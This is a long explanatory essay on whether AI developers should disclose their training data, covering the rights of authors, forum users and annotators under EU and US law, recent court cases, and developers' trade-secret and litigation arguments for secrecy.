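# Disclosing AI training data to protect the people who produced it, and the case for keeping it secret

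## Whose work trains language models, and what the law says about using it

Training data disclosure means revealing what material an AI model learned from. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by processing enormous amounts of text. People such as journalists, novelists, programmers, Wikipedia editors and forum users produced most of that text. Training data is everything a model learns from, including web text, books, code, licensed archives, conversations with users, human ratings of a model's answers and text that another model wrote. A data contributor is anyone who produced some of this data or is described in it.

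Most contributors cannot find out whether a developer used their work. Kochetkov (2026) argues in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that this is because developers and data intermediaries hold the evidence and authors do not. Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013 has required something similar from developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026. How much more disclosure developers owe, and to whom, depends first on who the contributors are and whether anyone needed their permission.

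### Who contributes at each stage

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Developers use text that exists in bulk, mostly web pages but also books, public code, encyclopedias, academic papers and forum threads. Almost anyone who has written publicly online may have contributed to this stage, and very few of them have ever dealt with the developer.

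A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on a smaller amount of more carefully chosen material. Paid annotators write good answers to sample requests. They also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses those judgments to train the model to give answers that people prefer. These annotators can be far fewer than the people who wrote the pretraining text. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described a team of about 40 contractors. Developers have since also hired specialists, such as lawyers and mathematicians, to write hard problems with answers that a computer can check. Chatbot users contribute too, where the terms of service let the developer train on their conversations.

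Licensed and synthetic data can enter at any stage. When a developer licenses an archive from a news publisher or a forum, it deals with a company, though individuals wrote the text. Synthetic data is text that a model generated. It has no human author in the ordinary sense, but it depends indirectly on people's work, because the model learned from human writing and developers often have it rewrite or expand a particular human document.

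A single document may pass through several organizations before a model is trained on it. If somebody posts a recipe on a personal blog, Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, may copy the page and offer it to anyone as part of its archive. Google researchers made a dataset called C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive, removing duplicates, menus, placeholder text and any page with a word from a list of obscenities. Other developers downloaded C4, filtered it again and mixed it with their own material. By then four copies of the recipe may exist, including the original, and a developer can train on the last one without ever visiting the blog.

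Developers reuse existing datasets because crawling the web is slow and expensive, a raw crawl is mostly junk, and researchers like to compare models on the same data. But each time a dataset is passed on, it can lose the author's name, the address of the page or its licence terms, so the developer may not know whose work it contains. A copy of a blog post made in 2019 also survives if the blogger deletes the post in 2024 or adds a notice refusing AI training.

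### What contributors may hold

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes an original text or program, and it lets the owner control copying. The owner is often not the writer. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, and a scholar may have signed an article over to a journal. A forum user typically keeps the copyright in a post but grants the platform a broad licence to use it. Open-source programmers let anyone copy their code, on conditions that commonly include keeping the author's name attached. Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, but not the facts in a text or a general style.

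Press publishers in the EU also have their own right over the online use of their publications, which lets them refuse that use as well as charge for it. *Copyright and AI training* (De la Vega, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in May 2026 that member states may not replace this right with only a claim to compensation.

Data protection law gives rights to the people a text describes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, someone whose address or illness appears in a forum thread has rights over that information, even if someone else wrote it. These include the right to learn that an organisation holds the information, to object to its use and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. The United States has no general federal equivalent, only state laws and laws for particular sectors.

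Annotators depend mostly on contract and labour law for protection. They normally sign away any copyright in their ratings and sample answers, which leaves them with a claim to the agreed pay and lawful working conditions. Chatbot users also depend on a contract, the terms of service, which they probably did not read.

Contributors may also want things they have no right to, such as credit, a share of the money, or the power to refuse. Kochetkov coded 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued between 2019 and 2026, mainly from the EU and the US, and found none that imposes a general duty on developers to acknowledge the authors whose works they trained on. The sample left out data protection law, so the finding covers only copyright and related AI rules. Under those rules, a novelist who would have agreed for a fee and one who would have refused at any price are in much the same position,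 because what either can do depends on whether the developer needed permission.

### Whether training needs permission

To train a language model, a developer normally copies works into a dataset, reformats them and processes them. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, described this as generally illegal unless an exemption applies. The legal basis for an exemption differs between the EU and the US.

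The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market permits text and data mining, meaning any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers, provided that they have lawful access to the work and the rights holder has not reserved the right to mine it. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. This opt-out is the nearest thing authors have to a veto over training under EU copyright law.

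The directive predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and lawyers have disputed whether "mining" covers training a model that generates text. The Court of Justice has its first chance to settle the question in a case against Google. The claimant, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in chatbot answers, including one about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right and claims no copyright in the articles.

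On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026), the Advocate General advising the court in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, concluded that training involves reproducing protected works and that the text and data mining exception generally permits this. He also checked that reading against the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. He found no reason in the test to read the exception more narrowly.

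But Szpunar reserved the right to refine his views on training, because he thinks the court should not answer the training questions at all. His reasons are that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, and that the questions were hypothetical because nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles. This may be the part of the opinion that matters most for disclosure, because a publisher got a claim about training to the EU's highest court, and the court's adviser would set it aside partly for lack of evidence that, if it exists, Google holds.

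He was less accommodating about retrieval, where a chatbot fetches an article when a user asks a question. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it is separate from training. It can infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot bypasses a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

None of this is final. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The EU has no copyright statute specific to generative AI, as De la Vega notes, but legislation may also change, and in May 2026 the European Commission called for evidence for a review of the 2019 directive. The EU institutions disagree on how to proceed. The European Parliament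 has been exploring whether to force developers to license copyrighted content, while Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, has insisted that the exception already covers training, as the think tank CEPA reported.

US law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that each case needs analysis under all four factors. The report is advisory, and courts are free to disagree with it.

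Court rulings so far are divided. In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with the developers of generative models on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not (Anthropic later settled). In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs could win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that both decisions depend on the facts before each court.

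On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit that ROSS, an AI start-up, had not made fair use of material from Westlaw, a legal research service. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

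The case also shows that a work can reach a model indirectly. ROSS wanted a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. It hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages labelled from great to irrelevant. The memo writers, some of whom worked for a subcontractor, took many of their questions from Westlaw headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. ROSS then trained on machine-readable versions of the memos. The trial judge compared the memo questions with 2,830 headnotes and concluded that any reasonable juror would have to find that LegalEase had copied 2,243 of them. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, could establish this copying because a lawsuit had put the memos before a court.

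The ruling's reach is unclear. ROSS advertised itself as a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its system wrote nothing new; it only returned passages from about ten million uncopyrighted opinions. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to try its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. The ruling binds the federal trial courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but most of the large suits against AI developers are in California and New York.

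The biggest of the New York suits is close to a decision. Judge Sidney Stein oversees a group of cases brought against OpenAI and Microsoft by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. Publishers alone assert 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he approved the filing of 56 outside briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US Justice Department had already taken OpenAI's side on training in a filing of 1 September. It argued that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge it separately from anything infringing that a model later produces. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) summarises the filing with general approval.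 Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

As of early December 2026, a developer that trained a generative model on lawful copies probably had the stronger legal argument in both the United States and Europe, though the most important judgments were still to come. Where a developer is legally vulnerable, the case tends to depend on facts that the developer knows and the contributor does not, such as how the developer got its copy or whether the page had an opt-out when it was crawled.

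### From named datasets to secrecy

Outsiders used to know more about what language models were trained on. In May 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed five sources, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. A filtered version of Common Crawl supplied 410 billion tokens and 60% of the mix. The rest came from Wikipedia, pages that Reddit users had linked to, and two book collections identified only as Books1 and Books2. OpenAI did not explain where the books came from. Still, a blogger who found one of their pages in Common Crawl could infer that GPT-3 might well have learned from it.

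Three years later, much less information about training data was available. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI mentioned publicly available data and data licensed from third parties, but declined to give details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers, including Google and Meta, also became less specific about their data during 2023.

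A developer can release a model's weights and still keep its training data secret. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it let people download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it, but it described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The weights do not fill that gap, because they are a very long list of numbers with no index of the documents that shaped them. For a contributor, a model is closed if its developer keeps the training data secret, even if anyone can download the model and people often call it open.

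The opposite is an open-data model, whose developer publishes the training data or describes it exactly enough for others to rebuild it. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released both the training data and the weights of its OLMo model. It could have released the data without the weights, since neither release depends on the other.

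## What each right requires a contributor to know

Anyone with enough patience can search the training data of an open-data model. Contributors to a closed model know only what its developer chooses to tell them, or what a law or a court makes it reveal. The usual argument for making it reveal more is that contributors need the information to use rights they already have. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) sets out this argument for copyright. In outline:

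1. Copyright owners have to enforce their own rights.
2. They cannot enforce or license a right if they cannot see that a developer is using their work.
3. Only the developer has the evidence.
4. So the developer should disclose it.

### How well the argument holds

Copyright owners must generally enforce their own rights. No public body searches training data for infringed novels, so the owner has to sue or negotiate. Other rights depend less on the individual to enforce them. Data protection authorities can open investigations themselves. Authorities in the US, Europe and Australia found that Clearview AI had broken privacy laws by training a facial recognition system on billions of images scraped from social media and other sites. But Matulionyte points out that nobody disputed that Clearview had used personal data. An authority that suspects the developer of a language model must first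 find out what the dataset contains, though it can at least demand documents.

A copyright owner who cannot show that a developer copied a work has no infringement case, and most creators seem not to know whether their work was copied. In a survey for the UK government's impact assessment on copyright and AI, which Kochetkov cites, 22% of artists reported that developers had used their work for training and 63% were unsure. Licensing depends less on this knowledge. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, put the number of content licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026, and a publisher can sign such a deal without seeing a dataset. But it will bargain less well if it can't tell whether the AI company already has its archive.

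Developers are not always the only ones with evidence of what a model was trained on. Stability AI announced that it had trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the public dataset LAION-5B, and people can search LAION's data on the website Have I Been Trained. A model's output can also show what it was trained on. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German case about song lyrics, the evidence that a model had memorised the lyrics came from prompting it. But a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, and public datasets mostly reveal the sources of older models. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, its complaint relied on what was known about GPT-2 and GPT-3, because OpenAI had published nothing comparable about GPT-4.

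A court can order a developer to produce evidence, but this is expensive and disputes over trade secrets complicate it. It also doesn't help an owner who wants to sell a licence rather than sue. The developer may not have the evidence either. Matulionyte cites a report that company lawyers have told commercial developers to mine everything and then destroy the training material. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, adds that EU law may encourage deletion, since the text and data mining exception for commercial developers lets them keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. A developer could still delete the works and keep a list of their titles and web addresses, because the list is not a copy of the works.

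Even if developers should disclose their training data, what they should disclose and to whom depends on the reason for disclosure. If the reason is that a novelist can't use her rights without knowing whether her book was used, the developer owes her an answer about that book, but doesn't necessarily have to publish the same information about everyone else's work.

### Five levels of disclosure

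Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, separate five things that people may mean by data transparency:

- Level 1a is information about the dataset, such as its size, its kinds of source, how the developer filtered it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.
- Level 1b is information about the supply chain: when, how and from whom the developer got the data, on what licence, through which vendors, and what the people who labelled it earned.
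- Level 2a is membership access. Someone submits a document, such as a book or a web page, and learns whether it is in the dataset.
- Level 2b is access to part of the data, for example a set of samples.
- Level 2c is access to everything the developer used in at least one stage, such as training or testing.

They then compare the aims of disclosure laws with their requirements and find what they call a specification gap. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act mostly call for descriptions, which belong to level 1, but several of the aims behind such laws need level 2. For example, the statement that a dataset includes copyrighted material would be true of almost any large language model's training data and is too vague to help a particular author.

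Applied to what contributors may want to do, the scheme gives roughly this:

| What the contributor wants to do | What they need to find out | Lowest level that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for unlicensed copying of a work | Whether the developer used the work, from which source, and when | 2a, plus 1b for that copy |
| Check that a developer respected an opt-out | Whether the developer used the work, and when it collected it | 2a, plus 1b for that copy |
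| Ask for credit as an author | Whether a particular model learned from the work | 2a |
| Check that a developer had a licence for an archive | Which archives it used and on what terms | 1b |
| See personal information, object to its use or get it erased | Whether the developer holds the information | 2a |
| Choose a chatbot whose developer did not train on personal data | Whether the datasets include any | 1a |
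| Challenge a developer's account of annotators' pay and conditions | Which vendors it used and what the workers earned | 1b |

Shen and colleagues give membership access alone as the minimum for copyright protection. That seems slightly too low, because confirming that a work is in the dataset does not show whether the developer bought or pirated the copy. The levels are also not strictly cumulative. Someone with the full dataset could find a particular novel in it but would still not know what the annotators earned.

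None of the purposes in the table requires samples or full access. Those matter more to a researcher studying whether the data represents a population fairly. They also matter to anyone who has to check that a developer answers membership queries truthfully, which an individual contributor cannot do.

### A novelist

Suppose a novelist's book is on sale and also circulates on pirate sites, and a developer's summary mentions a collection of 11,000 books from a certain website. The novelist still doesn't know whether her book is one of them. Matulionyte uses a similar example to show how little such a summary helps. The novelist needs to know which of her works the developer used, where it got them and preferably when.

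The source of a copy matters because one site may offer a book under licence while another offers a pirated copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the pirated copies led to a $1.5 billion settlement. The date it was made matters because websites change their terms, and because an opt-out probably doesn't affect copies a crawler has already made.

She can get part of the answer without the developer's help. The Atlantic, a US magazine, has published a tool for searching LibGen, a pirate library. If her book appears there, she knows a developer who downloaded LibGen could have trained on it. She still needs to find out which developers trained on it.

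An author who finds out that her work was used for training may have transferred her copyright to her publisher. The publisher then normally negotiates any licence, and her contract may give her no share of the fee. The law offers her even less if she wants credit. Kochetkov found no general duty to credit authors for training. He sorted 835 passages from 40 documents into eight categories, including transparency, inclusion and the distribution of responsibility. Transparency provisions were the most common, but they generally did not provide what an author would need to enforce a right.

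The closest things to a duty to credit contributors are proposals. In the US, the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena records that identify their works, and the CLEAR Act would require a notice for each work in a public database. Neither would entitle someone to credit simply for being the author, and both were pending when Kochetkov wrote. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, but its resolution is not binding.

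Kochetkov coded the documents without a second coder to check his judgments. This makes his figures on how often each theme occurs less reliable. It matters less for the finding that the duty is missing, which a single counterexample would disprove.

Authors have moral rights in many countries, including the right to be named on their work and to object to treatment of it that harms their reputation. Matulionyte argues that these rights could give an author a reason to know about training even if the developer had cleared every economic right. But they are limited in the US, and none of the documents in Kochetkov's sample applies them to training data. Like a novelist who wants to sue, one who wants credit needs to know whether her work was used for training, but so far she can do much less with that information.

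### A forum user

If a woman living in the EU describes her illness on a health forum under a pseudonym and a developer scrapes the thread, three articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affect what she can find out.

Article 13 applies when an organisation collects personal data directly from someone, as a chatbot provider does when it keeps a user's conversations for training. The organisation has to inform the person at the time. Article 14 applies when the data comes from elsewhere, which includes scraping, and normally gives the organisation at most a month to inform the person. Under Article 15, an organisation has to confirm, when a person asks, whether it is processing information about her. If it is, it has to give her a copy and tell her what it knows about the source.

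*Informing data subjects* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains what notice means for AI training. The developer must tell people who it is and how to reach it, why it is using the data and on what legal basis, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it, and what rights they have, including the right to complain to the authority. If it got the data indirectly, it must also say what kinds of data it holds and, where fairness requires, exactly where the data came from.

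In theory, the forum user is better off than the novelist. An Article 15 request is in effect a membership query about personal data, so Shen and colleagues' claim that no current policy mandates membership access seems too sweeping for personal data in the EU.

Scraping makes these rights hard to use. A developer that has copied millions of pages has no contact details for most of the people on them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, accept that it is often difficult and sometimes impossible to identify and inform these people. In such cases, an exception in Article 14 lets the developer publish a general notice instead.

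In CNIL's examples, a company that wants to train on its customers' data and still has their email addresses should write to them. A developer that scrapes forum comments usually doesn't have to identify the people who wrote them, because that would require collecting more personal information. The same generally applies to pseudonymous posts if the developer doesn't keep the pseudonyms. So the woman on the health forum will probably get no message, only a notice on the website of a company she may never have heard of.

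Whether she could recognise herself in the notice depends on how specific it is, since the forum's name would tell her far more than the word "health". When a developer has used many sources, CNIL generally accepts categories, such as specialised health discussion forums, perhaps with a few of the main sources named. Web addresses and collection dates are good practice but not compulsory. The EDPB draft seems to go further. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the draft calls for details of the crawler and as full a list of sources as possible.

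The EDPB also warns commercial developers against routinely relying on the exception. Its consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, so the wording may change. In *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), Privacy World doubts that public notices achieve much, since they are "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one".

If she does see the notice and sends an Article 15 request, the developer may be unable to find her data. The EDPB acknowledges that an organisation with a scraped dataset may struggle to identify the people in it. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require an organisation to gather extra information just to identify someone. If the organisation cannot identify her, the right of access does not apply unless she supplies enough information to identify herself. CNIL recommends that developers tell people what information to send.

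Here she might send her pseudonym and the address of the thread. She would then be revealing her illness to the developer to find out whether it already knew. If her brother wrote the post, she may not know there is anything to ask about. If the developer bought the dataset from a company that scraped the forum, she may have to write to both, because the EDPB treats each as responsible, in principle, for its own processing.

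The forum user also needs to know early enough to act. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the draft treats consent as generally unworkable for scraping at scale, so developers mainly rely on having a legitimate interest in the data. They then don't need her permission, but she has a right to object. An objection is most useful before training, because data is technically difficult to remove from a finished model. For sensitive data, CNIL recommends a reasonable interval between telling people and training, but only as good practice. Reed Smith reports that the draft also calls for a way to opt out before collection, which would help the forum user only if she knew that a developer was about to scrape the forum.

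### A paid annotator

An annotator who rates chatbot answers already knows that she produced training data. She may not know which developer's model it was for, since developers often hire annotators through vendors, and vendors may use subcontractors. She knows what she earned, but not what the developer paid the vendor for her work or what the developer tells the public about her working conditions.

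Shen and colleagues place details about data workers and their pay at level 1b, and cite reports of Kenyan annotators who did traumatising work without job security. They list two aims for protecting these workers, both of which involve informing someone other than the worker: letting consumers choose services built on fairly paid work, and checking that nobody used forced or child labour.

Disclosure can still help her, because she is one of the few people who can tell whether it is accurate. If a developer states that annotators at a named vendor earn at least a certain hourly rate, a worker there who earns less can complain to a regulator or a journalist. Shen and colleagues expect that corrections may have to come from such complaints, since questioning a model cannot reveal what its annotators earned. If the developer says only that it treats its workers fairly, she has almost nothing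 to contradict. If she has signed a confidentiality agreement, she would also need legal protection to complain publicly.

At level 1b, Shen and colleagues link data collection, consent and licensing to AB 2013, the AI Act or the GDPR, but they link no existing law to vendors, contracts or workers' pay. For those items, they look to laws on other supply chains, such as a 2010 California act that makes retailers and manufacturers disclose their standards on slavery and trafficking. Publishing facts about vendors, contracts and pay need not reveal any of the training text, so a developer could do it even if it had good reasons to keep the dataset secret.

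### Whether knowing would help

The law professors Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman argued to the US Copyright Office that training is fair use, so copyright owners have no legitimate interest in learning that their work was used. Matulionyte agrees that the copyright case for disclosure would lose its basis if courts or lawmakers decided that training never needs permission. But she thinks this is unlikely, because the law differs between countries and even the US rulings in favour of developers left some uses outside fair use.

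Buick makes the related point that disclosure only helps people enforce existing law. The same list of books could support a claim in the UK, whose data-mining exception covers only non-commercial use, and be nearly useless in Japan, which in 2018 allowed many kinds of computational use without the owner's permission. Even the UK claim depends on where the copying took place. Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that the training happened in the UK.

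This objection has some force, because if training on lawful copies is fair use, many novelists who got an answer would learn only that they had no case. But they would need to know where the developer got its copy to learn even that, so the objection is a poor reason to withhold the source. It also doesn't apply to the forum user, because the GDPR's duties of notice and access cover lawful processing too.

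Disclosure may mostly benefit large companies. Negotiating with millions of individual authors would cost too much, so Buick expects developers to sign deals with publishers that control big archives. Publishers would then have a reason to add an opt-out waiver to their standard contracts, and authors would find it hard to refuse. He doubts much of the money from these deals would reach authors.

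The deals so far fit this prediction fairly well. Jurcys and Fenwick write that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million, and the UK impact assessment found that most reported deals were between large rights holders and large developers.

But who benefits depends partly on the level of disclosure. Buick was writing about summaries that would not identify individual works, before the European Commission had published its template. A newspaper group can recognise its own domain names in a list of sources, but a freelancer whose articles appeared on thirty websites, or a novelist whose book came through a pirate library, cannot tell from such a list whether their work was used. A free, simple search that showed whether a work was in the training data would narrow that gap, and authors who found their books could sue together, as they did in *Bartz*. But it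 would not make each work worth much more to a developer. Buick calls transparency necessary but not sufficient, which seems right for individual authors who want to be paid.

People may ignore what developers disclose. Shen and colleagues cite the 50 disclosure forms for US home loans, which overwhelm borrowers and have not stopped predatory lending. They also describe how a US rule on labelling sesame led more products to list it, since a company is less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. A developer could similarly declare that all its datasets may contain copyrighted and personal material, whether or not it had checked. And a consumer who disliked what one developer disclosed might find no better alternative, because most developers train on much the same web data.

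These examples are about consumers choosing between products. A novelist who asks about her own book has good reason to read the reply, so the objection applies mainly to general summaries and notices. Shen and colleagues suggest writing those for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits. The woman on the health forum will probably never read a developer's privacy notice, but a privacy group could read twenty of them and tell the forum's members which developers named the forum.

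## Why developers withhold training data, and how their reasons hold up

Disclosure that helps a novelist or a privacy group may harm the developer, but developers have seldom explained how in detail. OpenAI covered the subject in one sentence of its GPT-4 report. The fullest public argument comes from xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models (it has since merged with SpaceX, and some reports now call it SpaceXAI). In December 2025, xAI sued California to stop it enforcing AB 2013. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) deals mainly with trade secrets and competition. Developers also have reasons they are less likely to put in a court filing, such as the fear of being sued.

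### Trade secrets

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because other people don't generally know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has nearly the same test, but adds that rivals must not be able to easily work out the information by legitimate means. Companies don't register trade secrets, so usually nobody checks whether information qualifies until there is a dispute.

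xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. To show that it keeps them secret, it points out that employees sign confidentiality agreements, that they can open only the datasets they need and only for a limited time, and that the company rehearses security breaches. These efforts are probably enough for anything that only xAI knows. Whether the information has value because rivals don't know it is a harder question, and the answer differs from one kind of information to another.

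In xAI's example about the names of sources, many developers seeking legal data would use court websites, but some might also use Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office, and so get material that their rivals lack. The name of a valuable source that no other developer uses may well be a trade secret, but the names of Common Crawl and Wikipedia can't be, because every competitor knows about them. Outsiders also learn of many other sources, because publishers often announce licensing deals and website owners can see in their server logs which companies' crawlers have visited, if the crawlers identify themselves.

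xAI also cites a 2006 ruling, *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems*, that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. This protects a complete list of sources better than it protects any one name on the list. A developer that told a newspaper whether it had used the newspaper's archive would reveal very little of the combination.

Developers have a stronger reason to keep their mixture proportions secret, meaning the share of training that each source supplies. They find good proportions by training many small models on different mixes and comparing the results, so a rival that learned the proportions could skip some expensive experiments. A rival could not work them out from the sizes of the datasets. Common Crawl, for example, held about 82% of the tokens available for GPT-3 but made up 60% of the training mix, because OpenAI drew on most of the smaller datasets more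 heavily. xAI argues convincingly that its choice of mixture would be extremely valuable to competitors, but AB 2013 doesn't seem to require developers to disclose it. The law requires the number of data points, which developers may give in general ranges.

Whether disclosing how data was filtered would help a rival depends on how detailed the disclosure is. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. Every developer removes duplicates, and xAI's motion describes this as an ordinary step. But a developer may also have built a classifier that scores each page for usefulness, and a rival that got the classifier and its cut-off score could copy them immediately. Contributors rarely need that much detail. People who have opted out do need to know whether the developer filters out opted-out works and how often the filter fails, but the developer can tell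 them that without publishing its code.

The prices in a developer's contracts with data vendors are useful to anyone bargaining with the same vendors, and the instructions to annotators may reveal what the developer is trying to improve. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using the data-labelling company Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it, because of concerns that a rival could learn Google's research priorities. There is less reason to keep annotators' pay secret, since it reveals little about how to build a model. A rival might use it to outbid the developer for the best annotators, but the rival could also learn it by asking them.

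### What rivals would gain

Developers spend heavily on finding good data that others aren't using. If they had to name it, xAI argues, "competitors would immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". The developer that found the data would then have paid to improve everyone's models, and would have less reason to search again. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument when he told The Verge in March 2023 that "training data is technology".

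How much a rival gains from learning the name of a data source depends on the kind of source. A rival can crawl a public website within days. To use a licensed archive, it has to negotiate its own licence, and the first developer may have paid for exclusive access. If the developer hired mathematicians to write new problems, the rival learns only that this may be worth trying. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for public sources that few people have noticed. But the people who wrote that material are among the least likely to find out about its use unless the developer discloses it. A publisher that licensed its archive has a contract, while the owner of an obscure forum may have no evidence of the use except a line in an old server log.

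Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted the summaries AB 2013 requires and haven't sued over the law. This suggests that publishing a general summary does little competitive harm. It is weak evidence about a detailed one, because both companies' summaries are high-level, especially OpenAI's.

The competitive harm from disclosure also fades with time. A rival in 2026 would gain less from the details of a 2023 dataset, unless newer models still depend on the same sources. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, including some that hardly anyone still uses. xAI cites this as evidence that the law does little for consumers, but it also weakens xAI's case for secrecy. A law could let developers wait a year or two before naming sources. A much longer wait would hurt contributors, since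 copyright owners in the US generally have three years to sue.

### Exposure to lawsuits

A developer that names its sources gives potential plaintiffs evidence. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, among the training data. The writers who brought *Kadrey v. Meta* that July cited the paper in their complaint. Later the same month, Meta released Llama 2 without a list of sources. The lawsuit can't have been the only reason, since Meta must have written most of the Llama 2 paper before the writers sued, but the episode showed other developers the legal risk of naming their sources. Apple also named the public datasets behind OpenELM, a small model it released in 2024, and two writers sued the company in 2025 because one of those datasets had included Books3.

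A developer that had used the same books without naming them would have been harder to sue. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a developer that publishes a list of titles might face very large damages. The *Bartz* settlement came to roughly $3,000 a book. Even a developer that would eventually win on fair use might spend years and many millions of dollars in court. The same incentive explains why some lawyers, as Matulionyte reports, advise developers to destroy their training material after use.

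The risk of lawsuits explains much of the secrecy but doesn't justify it, because secrecy keeps evidence from people who may have valid claims. The risk is a better argument against relying on voluntary disclosure. If every developer has to disclose the same things in the same detail, none attracts lawsuits merely by being more candid than the others. A vague requirement doesn't solve the problem, because the developer that discloses the most under it still takes the greatest legal risk.

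Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent lawsuits either. xAI had disclosed only broad categories of data, but in November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that Grok's makers had trained it on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Plaintiffs who sue may still struggle to learn what a developer used. In one case against Meta, the company identified just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

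### The cost of checking copyright

AB 2013 requires developers to state only whether their datasets include protected material. A list of every copyrighted work in them would be much harder to produce. Since copyright arises automatically, no register contains all protected works. No developer could research the ownership of billions of web pages, because authors sell their rights or leave them to heirs, and a single page can contain an article, a photograph and fifty comments that all belong to different people.

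This was the main difficulty with AB 412, a bill that California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. It would require developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on and give copyright owners a way to ask about their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers could not meet such a standard. It also predicted that the bill would drive out start-ups and entrench the largest companies, which could afford the lawyers and paperwork. Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to the 2026 session.

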